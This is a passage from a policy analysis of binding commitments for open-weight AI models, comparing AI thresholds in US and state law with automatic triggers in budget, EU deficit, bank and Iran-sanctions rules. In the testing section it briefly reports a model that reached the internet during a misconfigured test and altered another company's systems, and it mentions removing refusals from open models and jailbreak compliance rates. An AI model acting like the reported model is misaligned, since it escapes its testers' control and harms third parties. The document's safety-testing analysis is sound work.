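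In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA considered restricting open model weights or promoting openness before it settled on monitoring. It wanted the government to be able to restrict certain classes later. NTIA reasoned that the evidence was too thin to predict what models could do, and that even with perfect predictions, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov, *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024).

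The second point undercuts the plan. Monitoring can show what a model can do, but if even perfect knowledge of its abilities would leave the risks and benefits uncertain, officials would need another basis for deciding when to restrict it. NTIA's indicators and thresholds might have provided one if someone had set their values and required an agency to act on them.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than six months after NTIA reported. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3, released the following month, among the first models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies may have trained others in secret, but the election seems to explain the repeal better than any model nearing the threshold does, since Trump's party had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal the order. Some monitoring survived. Government evaluators tested Chinese open models in 2026, but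 no thresholds tied the results to a decision. The later Executive Order 14409 has a threshold but makes the review voluntary.

The January 2025 export rule, usually called the diffusion rule, updated its limit differently. It exempted closed models trained with less computation than the largest open-weight model, so any developer in the world could have raised the limit, and loosened American export controls, by releasing an open-weight model trained with more computation. This would have required no vote or official finding, and the limit could not have been lowered again if tests showed danger. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

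A rule with a threshold that changes over time can lapse for the same reason as a marginal-risk standard, but a new administration that disliked the diffusion rule ended it before that could happen.

### California and New York keep the number and soften the consequence

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut their models down, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so the bill did not rule out open weights, but the ban on unreasonably risky releases would have covered them. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold.

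Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he argued that its threshold, by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, could give the public false security while smaller, specialized ones proved just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which starts from the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the earlier bill's ban on risky releases.

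One defense of this that doesn't depend on lobbying is that a crude number does less harm when it triggers a duty to disclose than when it triggers a ban, because a developer caught by mistake has to do some paperwork but keeps its product. Experts Newsom had consulted after the veto had also emphasized transparency. Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, including their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and follow it. They may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so the state can enforce a company's commitments only until the company changes them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in that group.

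New York followed a similar path in less time. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 removed the ban, brought the text close to California's and cut the largest fines from $30 million to $3 million. By then several companies had trained models above 10²⁶ operations, so the ban would have applied to existing developers. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

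Few open models fall under either law. The released Chinese models are thought to be too small, and the heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues. A startup could publish weights as dangerous as a large company's without having to write a framework. Meta's revenue is far above the limit, so it would need a framework for an open model large enough to be covered. It could still publish the weights after a bad test result if its framework allowed it.

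## How have automatic triggers fared in other fields?

The AI laws are too new to show how a threshold fares over a decade, but governments have used automatic triggers for much longer in other fields, mostly to control public money. The five cases compared here differ in who measures, who decides, what happens if nobody acts, and what it takes to override the result. The American deficit laws of 1985 and 2011 count as one case but have separate rows in the table.

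| Trigger | Who measures | Who decides | If nobody acts | What an override takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare payment formula, 1997–2015 | The agency that runs Medicare | Nobody, since the formula sets the cut | Doctors' fees fall | An act of Congress |
| US deficit law of 1985 | Government budget officials | The president, who must order the cuts | Spending falls | An act of Congress |
| US Budget Control Act of 2011 | The president's budget office | Nobody, since the law sets the cuts | Spending falls | An act of Congress, normally with 60 Senate votes |
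| EU Stability and Growth Pact, 2003 | The European Commission | The member states' finance ministers | The procedure stalls | Enough ministers withholding their votes |
| US bank rules of 1991 | Regulators, from each bank's capital | Regulators, whom the law orders to act | The bank carries on, and the regulators break the law | A change in the law |
| UN sanctions on Iran, 2025 | The governments that complain | The same governments | Sanctions return | A Security Council resolution, which any permanent member can veto |

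### Seventeen cancelled cuts

Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, pays doctors according to a fee schedule. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula, the Sustainable Growth Rate, to control this spending. If spending exceeded a target, the formula lowered fees in later years until the program had recovered the excess.

Medicare spending first exceeded the target in 2002, and physician fees fell by 4.8 percent. Congress did not let any later cut take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) lists 17 laws overriding the formula between 2003 and April 2014, five of them for 2010. Three times that year, an override expired before the president had signed the next one. The first two gaps did no harm, because Medicare waits at least two weeks before paying a claim. After the third, which lasted 25 days,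 Congress restored the higher fees retroactively.

The design was strong on paper because a formula triggered the cut, which took effect unless both chambers and the president agreed to stop it. But a cut would hurt doctors immediately, while taxpayers would hardly notice the savings, so Congress and the president had little reason to let it take effect.

Each override also made the next one harder to refuse. The original law limited a cut to 7 percent a year. From late 2006, Congress wrote each override so that, when it expired, fees would be calculated as if it had never existed, and the missed cuts would take effect all at once. Officials estimated the cut due on January 1, 2012, at 27.4 percent. Congress had a time-inconsistency problem, and the penalty for its delays fell on doctors rather than legislators.

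Repeal was expensive for a related reason. Congress's budget office has to assume that current law will take effect, so its forecasts included cuts that nobody expected to happen, and abolishing them counted as new spending. In 2007 it estimated the ten-year cost at $177 billion to $331 billion, depending on what replaced the formula. By February 2013 spending on doctors had slowed, and the estimate for a ten-year freeze in fees had fallen to $138 billion, from $273 billion seven months earlier. According to Hahn and Blom's *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015 (MACRA; P.L. 114-10)* (2015), President Obama signed the repeal on April 16, 2015.

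The formula still had some effect after Congress began overriding it. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits, calls it a failure as a way to set fees but a useful "action-forcing mechanism". CRFB's *The Sustainable Growth Rate* (2015) calculates that Congress had offset 98 percent of the cost of its overrides since 2004 with savings elsewhere, though some of those savings were gimmicks and others were due ten years later. It also describes the yearly overrides as a "lobbying bonanza". The Congressional Research Service is more doubtful about the savings, since Congress didn't offset every override and all 17 override laws contained other provisions that added to spending.

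### Deficit cuts and how large they were

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a ceiling for the federal deficit that fell from $171.9 billion in fiscal year 1986 to zero in 1991. If officials forecast a deficit above the ceiling, allowing a $10 billion margin in most years, the president had to cut spending by a uniform percentage, with half of the cuts coming from defense. Social Security and several programs for the poor were exempt.

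The first serious dispute was over who should measure the deficit. The president's budget office and Congress's made a joint estimate, which the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit agency, GAO, reviewed before reporting the cuts the president had to order. In July 1986 the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* that an official of the legislative branch could not compel the president to act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), Congress responded with a 1987 law that gave the final calculation to the president's budget office, postponed the deadline for a balanced budget by two years, and raised the 1989 deficit ceiling from $72 billion to $136 billion. The Bipartisan Policy Center notes that the new ceiling was loose enough for Congress and the president to avoid that year's cuts with very little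 effort.

The measure was also open to manipulation. Officials took one reading of the deficit in August, so an agency could delay a payment to keep it out of the reading, or the government could sell an asset to improve one year's figure without changing its long-term finances.

In *Budget Sequesters*, Keith (2004) counts five rounds of automatic cuts under the 1985 law and its successor. Two were accidents in fiscal year 1991, one caused by a drafting error and the other taking only $13 from every $1 million. The other three enforced the deficit ceilings, and only the first stayed fully in place. In those three years the actual deficit exceeded the ceiling by an average of about $60 billion.

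The cuts due under these laws and the Medicare formula varied greatly in size, and so did their fate.

| Cut | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare fees, 2002 | 4.8% | Took effect |
| Federal programs, fiscal 1986 | 4.9% defense, 4.3% other | Took effect in full |
| Federal programs, fiscal 1988 | 10.5% defense, 8.5% other | A budget deal replaced it after two months |
| Federal programs, fiscal 1990 | 4.3% defense, 5.3% other | Congress reduced the savings from $16.1 billion to $4.55 billion |
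| Federal programs, fiscal 1991 | 34.7% defense, 31.6% other | A budget deal replaced it |
| Medicare fees, January 2012 | 27.4% | Congress cancelled it |
| Medicare, under the 2011 law | 2% at most | Congress has repeatedly extended it |

None of the cuts above 6 percent lasted. Small cuts didn't always last either. Congress reduced the one for 1990 and began cancelling Medicare cuts while the formula still limited them to 7 percent. But a consequence that is too severe to carry out seems likely to be overridden, even if it is automatic.

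The 1991 cut would have taken about a third of the funding from every program that wasn't exempt. That threat led President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders to agree in the fall of 1990 on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years. Phil Gramm, one of the law's sponsors, later said its purpose had always been "to have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action". But the agreement also replaced the fixed ceilings with limits on new spending and new tax cuts, so legislators dropped the ceilings when they were most effective.

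Congress used the same method in 2011. It created a committee to find at least $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years, with automatic cuts to begin in 2013 if no law saving at least $1.2 trillion followed. Nobody could dispute whether the trigger had been met, because it depended only on whether such a law had passed. The committee failed, and the cuts began after a two-month delay.

Congress then raised the spending limits in four laws between 2013 and 2019. Driessen and Labonte (2018), in *Discretionary Spending Levels Under the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018*, found that one of these laws reversed $80 billion of the $97 billion in cuts due for fiscal year 2018. Exemptions for emergencies, military operations and other purposes allowed nearly another $2 trillion in spending outside the limits over the decade.

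This trigger was probably still worth having. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Were the Discretionary Spending Caps Effective?* (2023), spending covered by the limits was lower in every year from 2012 to 2019 than forecasters had projected before the law. The comparison can't separate the law's effect from other changes after the forecast. Even when legislators overrode the limits, they often offset the higher spending by extending a different set of automatic cuts, in programs such as Medicare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019). Those cuts were due to end in 2021, but by 2019 legislators had extended them through 2029.

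### Finance ministers judging each other

The EU's Stability and Growth Pact limits a government's annual deficit to 3 percent of GDP. Moving toward a penalty required a majority of ministers, whereas in the American case legislators needed a majority to stop a cut. The European Commission monitors the figures and recommends each step, and the finance ministers, meeting as the Council, vote on it.

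*The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* (Dutzler and Hable, 2005) describes how the Council handled excessive deficits in Germany and France, the two largest countries in the eurozone. The Council found an excessive deficit in Germany in January 2003 and in France that June. In the fall the Commission concluded that neither country had done enough to correct its deficit and asked the Council to order them to act, the last step before sanctions. The ministers voted on November 25, but the proposal did not get the required majority.

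Nobody needed to deny that the deficits were above 3 percent of GDP. Dutzler and Hable attribute the result to mutual backing between the accused countries and others that expected to be accused later. The ministers' terms differed little in practice from the Commission's. The Commission had also proposed giving both countries until 2005, and it wanted France to reduce its deficit by 1 percent of GDP, while the ministers settled for 0.8 percent. But the ministers refused to take a binding step toward sanctions.

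The ministers instead adopted conclusions that suspended both procedures. The Commission sued, and the *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the conclusions because the ministers had not followed their own rules. But the Court also held that a failed vote is not a decision, so it had nothing else to annul. Under the pact's regulation, the whole procedure was meant to take ten months. Nothing followed if the ministers missed a deadline, however, so a country could escape a penalty without anyone formally excusing it.

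After the European debt crisis, the EU reversed this default for some penalties. The European Parliament describes a rule under which a sanction that the Commission proposes takes effect unless the ministers reject it by a qualified majority. A simplified example shows how much this changes. Twelve countries used the euro in 2003 and the accused country could not vote, which left eleven. If each had one vote and the majority was two-thirds, eight votes were needed to act and four could block action. Under the reversed rule, eight votes are needed to stop a penalty and four are enough to save it. (Real votes are weighted by country size.)

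The reversed voting rule didn't produce a fine when the ministers found on July 12, 2016, that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. Fines could have reached 0.2 percent of GDP, or about €360 million for Portugal. According to Gros (2016), in *The second death of the Stability Pact*, a fine would have been final unless two-thirds of the ministers opposed it. But on July 27 the Commission proposed cancelling the fines, and on August 8, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure*, the ministers chose not to reverse its proposal. The new rule had moved the discretion from the ministers to the Commission. No country had ever paid such a fine, according to auf dem Brinke (2016), in *The excessive deficit procedure has never led to a fine*.

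Applying the EU's budget rules more strictly has also drawn criticism. In March 2026 the European Fiscal Board, an EU advisory body, complained that the Commission had become too "mechanical" in judging draft budgets and gave too little weight to other economic conditions, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board warns against "mechanical" application of Stability and Growth Pact*.

### Bank rules that act on an old number

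The difficulty with automatic triggers for American banks was the measure they relied on. The banking crisis of the 1980s cost the funds that insure deposits an estimated $125 billion or more, according to GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996). Regulators had been free to decide how firmly to treat a troubled bank, and they often chose cooperation. *Bank Supervision*, GAO's 1991 review of 72 cases, concluded that regulators should have taken stronger action in 37. When regulators used their toughest powers, the banks' condition typically improved.

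Congress responded that year by taking away some of the regulators' discretion. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *12 U.S.C. § 1831o*, sorts banks into categories by capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. It provides that regulators "shall" take prompt corrective action, which must become more severe as capital falls. If a failure causes the insurance fund a material loss, an inspector general must report in writing on why the regulators didn't prevent it. None of these steps requires a vote by legislators or bankers.

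The rules did not prevent the next wave of losses. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 failures of insured institutions since 2007, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion. GAO also compared failed banks that had gone through the mandatory process with those that had not. American Banker's *GAO* reports that the process did little to reduce the fund's losses.

That comparison includes only banks that failed. Suppose the rules applied to 100 troubled banks, rescued 60 of them and did nothing for the other 40. A study of the 40 failures would find no benefit, although the rules had saved most of the banks they reached. GAO's result therefore doesn't settle whether the rules were worth having, but it does show that the rules often acted too late for the banks that failed.

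Capital is a lagging measure because a bank can make bad loans for years before its accounts record the losses. GAO warned of this in 1991, before Congress made capital the trigger. Congress presumably chose capital because it was already in the accounts and hard to dispute. In 2011 GAO found that regulators had often recognized problems early but responded inconsistently, the problem the 1991 law was meant to fix. In 2024 GAO was still suggesting additional triggers based on risks such as exposure to interest rates or poor management. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, GAO urged regulators to fix weaknesses in how they escalate concerns, in a 2024 report also called *Bank Supervision*.

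Triggers based on findings of poor management would fire earlier than those based on a bank's capital ratio, but such findings are much easier to contest. Choosing between compute thresholds and capability thresholds for AI involves the same tradeoff.

### Sanctions that returned without a vote in favor

A 2015 nuclear agreement suspended UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear program. If a participant complained of "significant non-performance", the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. France, Germany and the United Kingdom made such a complaint in late August 2025.

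On September 19 the Council voted down a draft that would have continued the sanctions relief. Four members voted in favor (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations record. A week later the Council also rejected a proposal from Russia and China to postpone the return of sanctions until April 18, 2026 (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The sanctions came back on the evening of September 27.

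The complaining governments did not need to win a vote, because France or the United Kingdom could have vetoed the first draft even if it had attracted nine supporters. Overriding the trigger required the consent of governments that had just used it, whereas legislators could cancel the Medicare formula's cuts and were glad to do so.

This trigger also worked without a precise measure. The standard was "significant non-performance," and the three governments that declared it were parties to the dispute. According to UN News (2025), Russia's ambassador said they had skipped the agreement's procedure for settling disputes and had no legal grounds to act. The sanctions returned despite his objection, but it gives Russia a reason not to enforce them, and sanctions depend on countries enforcing them. The trigger would also have restored the sanctions if the complaint had been mistaken, unless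 the three governments changed their minds.

### What five cases can support

In the triggers that held best, the consequence followed unless someone acted to stop it, and somebody who wanted the consequence could block an override. The Iran sanctions had both features. The Medicare formula and the deficit laws had only the first, and legislators cancelled or softened most of the larger cuts, though they sometimes offset the cost. The European pact of 2003 had neither. The bank rules fit this pattern less neatly, because their main weakness was that the trigger fired late.

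Five cases can't establish this as a general rule. Four are about public finance or banking, three are American, and the laws of 1985 and 2011 use mostly the same mechanism. All are well known, partly because of how they turned out, so the sample probably leaves out triggers that worked without attracting attention. A trigger that never fires is also hard to interpret. The 1990 budget law required Congress to offset the cost of new benefits and tax cuts, and that requirement never led to an automatic cut. Keith explains that Congress often complied, but it also labelled some spending as an emergency, and in December 2002 it reset the account to zero to prevent automatic cuts.

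Belu Manescu, Bova and colleagues (2023) used panel regressions to compare EU countries' budgets between 1998 and 2019. Having a national budget rule made no apparent difference to whether a country complied with the EU's rules, but countries that had well-designed national rules and obeyed them complied more often. Governments that care about deficits may both write better rules and borrow less, so the study can't show that the design caused the higher compliance.

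### Where AI differs

It is harder to measure whether an AI model has crossed a threshold than whether a budget has. Governments and banks already kept the accounts that these triggers used, and people still exploited the timing of the deficit estimate. No comparable account exists for a model's ability to help with a weapon, and a 3 percent deficit limit has no equivalent of Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity." The closest parallels are capital ratios, which measure the wrong thing slightly too late, and the Iran complaint, which relied on the judgment of named parties.

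The mistakes in these cases were also mostly reversible. After the 25-day gap in 2010, Congress repaid doctors what they had lost. It could cancel 16 Medicare cuts and still allow the seventeenth, and a budget deal in 1987 undid two months of automatic cuts. Even the losses from bank failures fell on an insurance fund, which can be refilled. If a restriction on an open-weight model lapsed for 25 days, its developer could publish the weights, and a later vote could not recall them.

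Some of these triggers would also be too slow for open AI models. The Commission reported on Germany's deficit on November 19, 2002, and the ministers' vote failed more than a year later. Open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so even the ten months envisaged in the pact's regulation would be too long. The 1985 law took about two months from its August estimate to the final order for cuts, and the Iran procedure took 30 days. Either would finish before an open equivalent arrived, but the 1985 process began on a set date and the Iran procedure began with a formal complaint, while a model can cross a threshold months before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

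## How could a commitment be made to hold?

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. A general who burns the bridge behind his army can't retreat, so the enemy believes he will fight. Schelling also noticed that a company benefits from the right to be sued, because few people would lend money to a company that no court could hold to its word.

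The philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) uses a story from Homer to explain how people bind themselves. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering toward them, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. Two of Elster's conditions for binding oneself are that the act must set something in motion in the outside world, which rules out a private resolution, and that it must be easier to do now than the thing it secures would be to do later. A safety framework that a company can rewrite alone fails the first of these conditions.

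Elster later grew more doubtful about applying the idea to politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he repeats the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics try to bind others, never themselves. This fits the dispute over open models fairly well, since restriction advocates want to bind developers and openness advocates want to bind regulators. A commitment that both camps could trust would have to give someone else control over part of each side's later decision.

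### Restriction as the default

A rule is harder to evade if the restriction applies automatically and somebody has to act to lift it. For an open-weight model, this means the weights stay unpublished until a tester clears them. Whether the restriction holds also depends on who can lift it. The UN sanctions on Iran returned because governments that wanted them could block an override, whereas Congress could cancel Medicare's automatic fee cuts and usually did.

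OpenAI proposed the opposite default in its federal blueprint of June 2026. Developers would have to submit models for testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, before release. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up. If CAISI could finish eight evaluations a year and developers submitted twelve models, four could be released untested. If restriction were the default, those four would wait, and their developers would have a reason to lobby for a larger testing budget.

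That default also lets an agency ban a model by doing nothing, and Interconnects predicts that the US government will delay some open models indefinitely. A deadline can protect developers without allowing the release of untested models if a second accredited tester takes over whenever the agency misses it.

Automatic rules still need someone to enforce them. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the FRONTIER Act would give enforcement to an under secretary of commerce appointed by the secretary, and would permanently override state rules. If the under secretary lost interest, nobody else could enforce the rules. Congress could also let state attorneys general enforce the federal rule, but developers would then face fifty more enforcers.

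### Who tests, and what an unclear result means

Almost everyone in the debate now supports independent testing, but few people say who would do it. OpenAI's blueprint relies on private assessors, an industry that Khan says would have to start from scratch. Khan suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers would still need the developers' models, methods and talent, and Khan warns that the most technically capable company can easily influence an office that keeps revising its own standards. If developers choose and pay private testers, a strict tester may lose the next contract. A government could avoid that problem by collecting fees from all developers and assigning testers by lot.

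Painter (2025), METR's policy director, adds in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that outside experts need to check how companies interpret their test results. A company may publish exploratory tests as though they had shown the limit of a model's ability, he observes. To show the limit, the company has to set harder and harder tasks until the model fails some, which is becoming difficult. METR built AI research tasks that take experts eight hours, and by early 2025 models did about as well on them as the experts had done after two hours.

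Testers will therefore often report that they cannot rule out a dangerous ability, and a rule has to specify whether that counts as crossing the threshold. Suppose testers examine 20 models, two of them dangerous. They fail to rule out danger in 95 percent of the dangerous models and 40 percent of the harmless ones. They prove danger in half of the dangerous models and wrongly claim to have proved it in 2 percent of the harmless ones.

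| Rule | Dangerous models published | Harmless models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the model unless testers rule out danger | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| Hold the model only if testers prove danger | 1.0 | 0.4 |

With these invented figures, the stricter rule holds back between seven and eight more harmless models for each additional dangerous model it stops. An agreement can instead treat "cannot rule out" as the start of a limited hold, during which the tester runs a larger trial, so that most harmless models would come out late instead of never. Some results will still be unclear after the larger trial, so the agreement also has to specify who loses in that case. The argument for ruling against the developer is that nobody can recall published weights.

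### Warning levels below the threshold

A warning level set below the threshold gives the parties time to prepare. When a model reaches it, the developer has to book a tester, help pay for the slower trials and announce what it will do if the model crosses the threshold. Karnofsky's buffer applies the consequence before the threshold is reached, but a warning level requires only preparation, so a developer gives up less by accepting it.

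Officials need to set it further below the threshold than intuition suggests. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model some attacks as a chain of steps that must all succeed. The attacker's overall chance is then the product of the chances at each step,

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If a novice has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each of four steps, the overall chance of success is about 6 percent. A model that raises the chance at each step to 60 percent brings the overall chance to 13 percent, and one that raises it to 70 percent brings the overall chance to 24 percent. In the last case, a test of any single step would show only a modest improvement, even though the overall chance would have almost quadrupled.

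The warning level also has to be far enough below the threshold for the slowest test to finish before the threshold is reached. If the overall chance rises by one percentage point a month, a warning level four points below the threshold leaves four months, which is too short for a trial that takes eight. If progress doubles in speed, it leaves only two months.

Painter reports that firm commitments lead companies to hire more security and safety staff, because managers realize that this work could hold up the next model. But small developers may not be able to do much with the notice. Someone at a startup of about 30 people told him that meeting advanced security requirements might take the entire team. Warnings can also lose their effect. If several models stay above the warning level for two years and nothing happens, people may start to see that as normal.

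### Testing before the weights are out

NTIA recommended in 2024 that the government define which models should undergo testing before their weights are published. A case from 2026 supports the idea. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a hacking test because Irregular, an outside testing company, had misconfigured the environment. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed the breach on August 5, weeks after customers gained access to the model. It planned to publish the weights of the next version, which the article argues is no reason to test that version less rigorously. The breach also shows that independent testers make mistakes and that testing a capable model can be dangerous.

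The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* objects that users will modify an open model within days, so a federal test of the original would soon be obsolete and would still give users a misleading sense of official approval. This is a strong objection to testing only the published version. Testers can partly answer it by modifying the model as a determined user would, for example by removing refusals and training it further on dangerous material, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They can't try techniques that nobody has invented yet, which is a reason to set the threshold for an open model somewhat below the level of real concern.

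Some open developers want to release their models in stages. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* combines staged releases with support for defenders and research on whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. A developer might first sell access on its own servers, then let vetted researchers download the weights, and finally publish them. At each stage, the developer would see how people try to misuse the model. But people who know the developer is watching may behave differently, and one leaked copy of the weights would end the process.

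### Bonds, liability and benefits that a developer can lose

A developer can make its promise more credible by depositing money with a third party, which would keep the money if the developer published a model without clearance. The deposit has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from publishing, even after allowing for lax enforcement. If that gain grows, a deposit set as a share of revenue would keep up better than a fixed sum, although a startup with little revenue would have little to lose.

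Liability requires no deposit, but it takes effect only after harm, and a developer can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a release carries a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, for an expected harm of $100 million. A developer worth $200 million could lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance could close the gap if an insurer could price the risk. Khan thinks liability would give the other duties in OpenAI's blueprint consequences, but finds that the blueprint states liability only as a principle, without a workable standard.

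A government can also make a legal benefit, such as eligibility for contracts or protection from certain lawsuits, depend on keeping the commitment. The government then doesn't have to collect a fine. But a developer outside the scheme has no benefit to lose, and officials who depend on a company's models may be reluctant to punish it.

### Common minimum thresholds

If each company sets its own threshold, the strictest company loses business to the others. Anterola and colleagues argue that thresholds outsiders can't compare or audit create a race to the bottom, because a company can claim to be as careful as its rivals while requiring less of itself. They propose a common minimum and a shared method of measurement, which would leave any company free to be stricter.

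Current frameworks are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking describe roughly the same harm, but OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm it would cause. One model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's version 3.0 has no hacking threshold.

Anterola and colleagues convert these descriptions into expected annual harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They add the results and multiply the total by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public service. The factor can be higher for open weights, since users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Suppose a model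 offered as a service would add $600 million in harm and the agreed limit is $1 billion. If publishing the weights doubles the exposure factor, the added harm is $1.2 billion, so the developer could sell access to the model but not publish its weights.

A restriction advocate would welcome this as an accurate description of open release. An openness advocate could reply that the factor decides the outcome and that nobody has measured it. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weakest on how release conditions affect harm, and that the figures come from their own assumptions. For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence to support any numerical minimum.

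Negotiating a common minimum creates legal problems too. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* observes that a company that helps set a threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can clear it. American antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them when the article appeared. According to Axios, critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. A public agency could reduce both problems by setting the minimum itself after open consultation, though it would still get much of its technical advice from the companies it regulates.

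### Listing every change

Zhu found that companies had not fully disclosed most material changes to their frameworks, and proposed a legal duty to list each change. This duty would be more effective if weaker commitments also took effect only after a delay. If a company had to announce a weaker commitment six months before it applied, and couldn't apply it to any model that had already reached a warning level, the company would gain little by rewriting the rule for a model it was about to release.

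A list doesn't stop a company from weakening its promises, and if the promises were vague from the start, there is little to list. Companies could also hide the important details. Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would publish safety reports but remove information to protect security and trade secrets. Khan thinks those categories are "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan would have developers file a complete, confidential copy with a regulator, and would name someone to rule on disputed deletions.

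### Guarantees for openness

Openness advocates have reason to distrust a threshold that officials can lower. Mowshowitz describes an early objection that the FRONTIER Act wouldn't ban open models but would let a regulator move the thresholds. He replies that no law can both deal with catastrophic risks and let anyone publish any model regardless of what the government learns about it.

Congress could make a narrower guarantee by barring federal agencies and states from restricting a model that has passed its test, and by protecting the developer from lawsuits over the tested danger. Advocates of restriction would give up less than it seems, because a ban on a published model can't recall the copies. But they would lose the threat of liability, which might make a developer test more carefully. They would give up more with a promise about future models. Congress could allow an agency to lower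 the threshold only after publishing new evidence and waiting a year, but that is a long time to wait if the evidence is alarming.

The two camps need different remedies. If a government blocks a model that has passed, a court can award damages and order the government to lift the block. If the agreement instead released developers from their promises whenever the government broke one, a dispute over a harmless model could end with a developer publishing a dangerous one.

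The freedom to publish also doesn't oblige anyone to do so. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring large developers to release small "analog" models, scaled-down versions of their best closed ones, so that outside researchers could study something close to the frontier. It presents this as a way to increase both safety and innovation. But small models would be poor substitutes for a business that wanted frontier ability.

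### The Manhattan Institute's trade

The October 2026 Manhattan Institute proposal by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer contains several of these devices. Companies that claimed antitrust protection would have to publish capable open models on a schedule, after independent tests.

The companies want what the proposal offers. An article in Just Security reports that in-house lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at rival companies because the law is too unclear. Existing protections are only partial, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, and an agreement to slow development could look like an agreement to restrict output. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*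 (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his idea within hours.

Gupta, Fuller and Speer say that American open releases are now voluntary and one-off, so businesses can't plan around them. Because anyone can host an open model, competition among hosts pushes its price toward the cost of computing.

The trade gives a company something to lose if it stops publishing, but it could also give some companies a reason to fail the evaluation. A company that would rather keep its models closed, perhaps because it fears distillation, could keep its antitrust protection without publishing anything if its models failed. The evaluator would therefore have to guard against developers that might exaggerate a dangerous ability, as well as the more familiar problem of developers hiding one. One remedy is to require a company whose model fails to offer a less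 dangerous model instead.

The word "capable" also needs a definition, or a company could meet the schedule with models nobody wants. Suppose each release had to match the best Chinese open model and stay within an evaluator's fixed limit of 100 on a danger scale. If the best Chinese model scored 90 and gained two points a month, after five months no American model could meet both requirements. The range of models that could meet both may already be narrowing. Gupta, Fuller and Speer note that the UK AI Security Institute estimated the Chinese lag on hacking tasks at six to ten months in 2025, then lowered that estimate to four to seven.

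They also cite a 2025 government test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. That is a reason to prefer American models for a bank's customer service. The result is less informative about attackers, who can train the refusals out of either country's open models.

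The trade would mainly restrain companies that want to keep their models closed. An open developer that didn't need antitrust protection could still publish a model that had failed its test, so Congress would need a separate rule for such developers. Companies could also leave once releasing models cost them more than the protection was worth. If the protection were worth $300 million a year, a company would stay while each year's release cost it $200 million in sales, but leave if that rose to $500 million. It would keep whatever it had learned from its rivals while it was protected.

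### Limits on any binding promise

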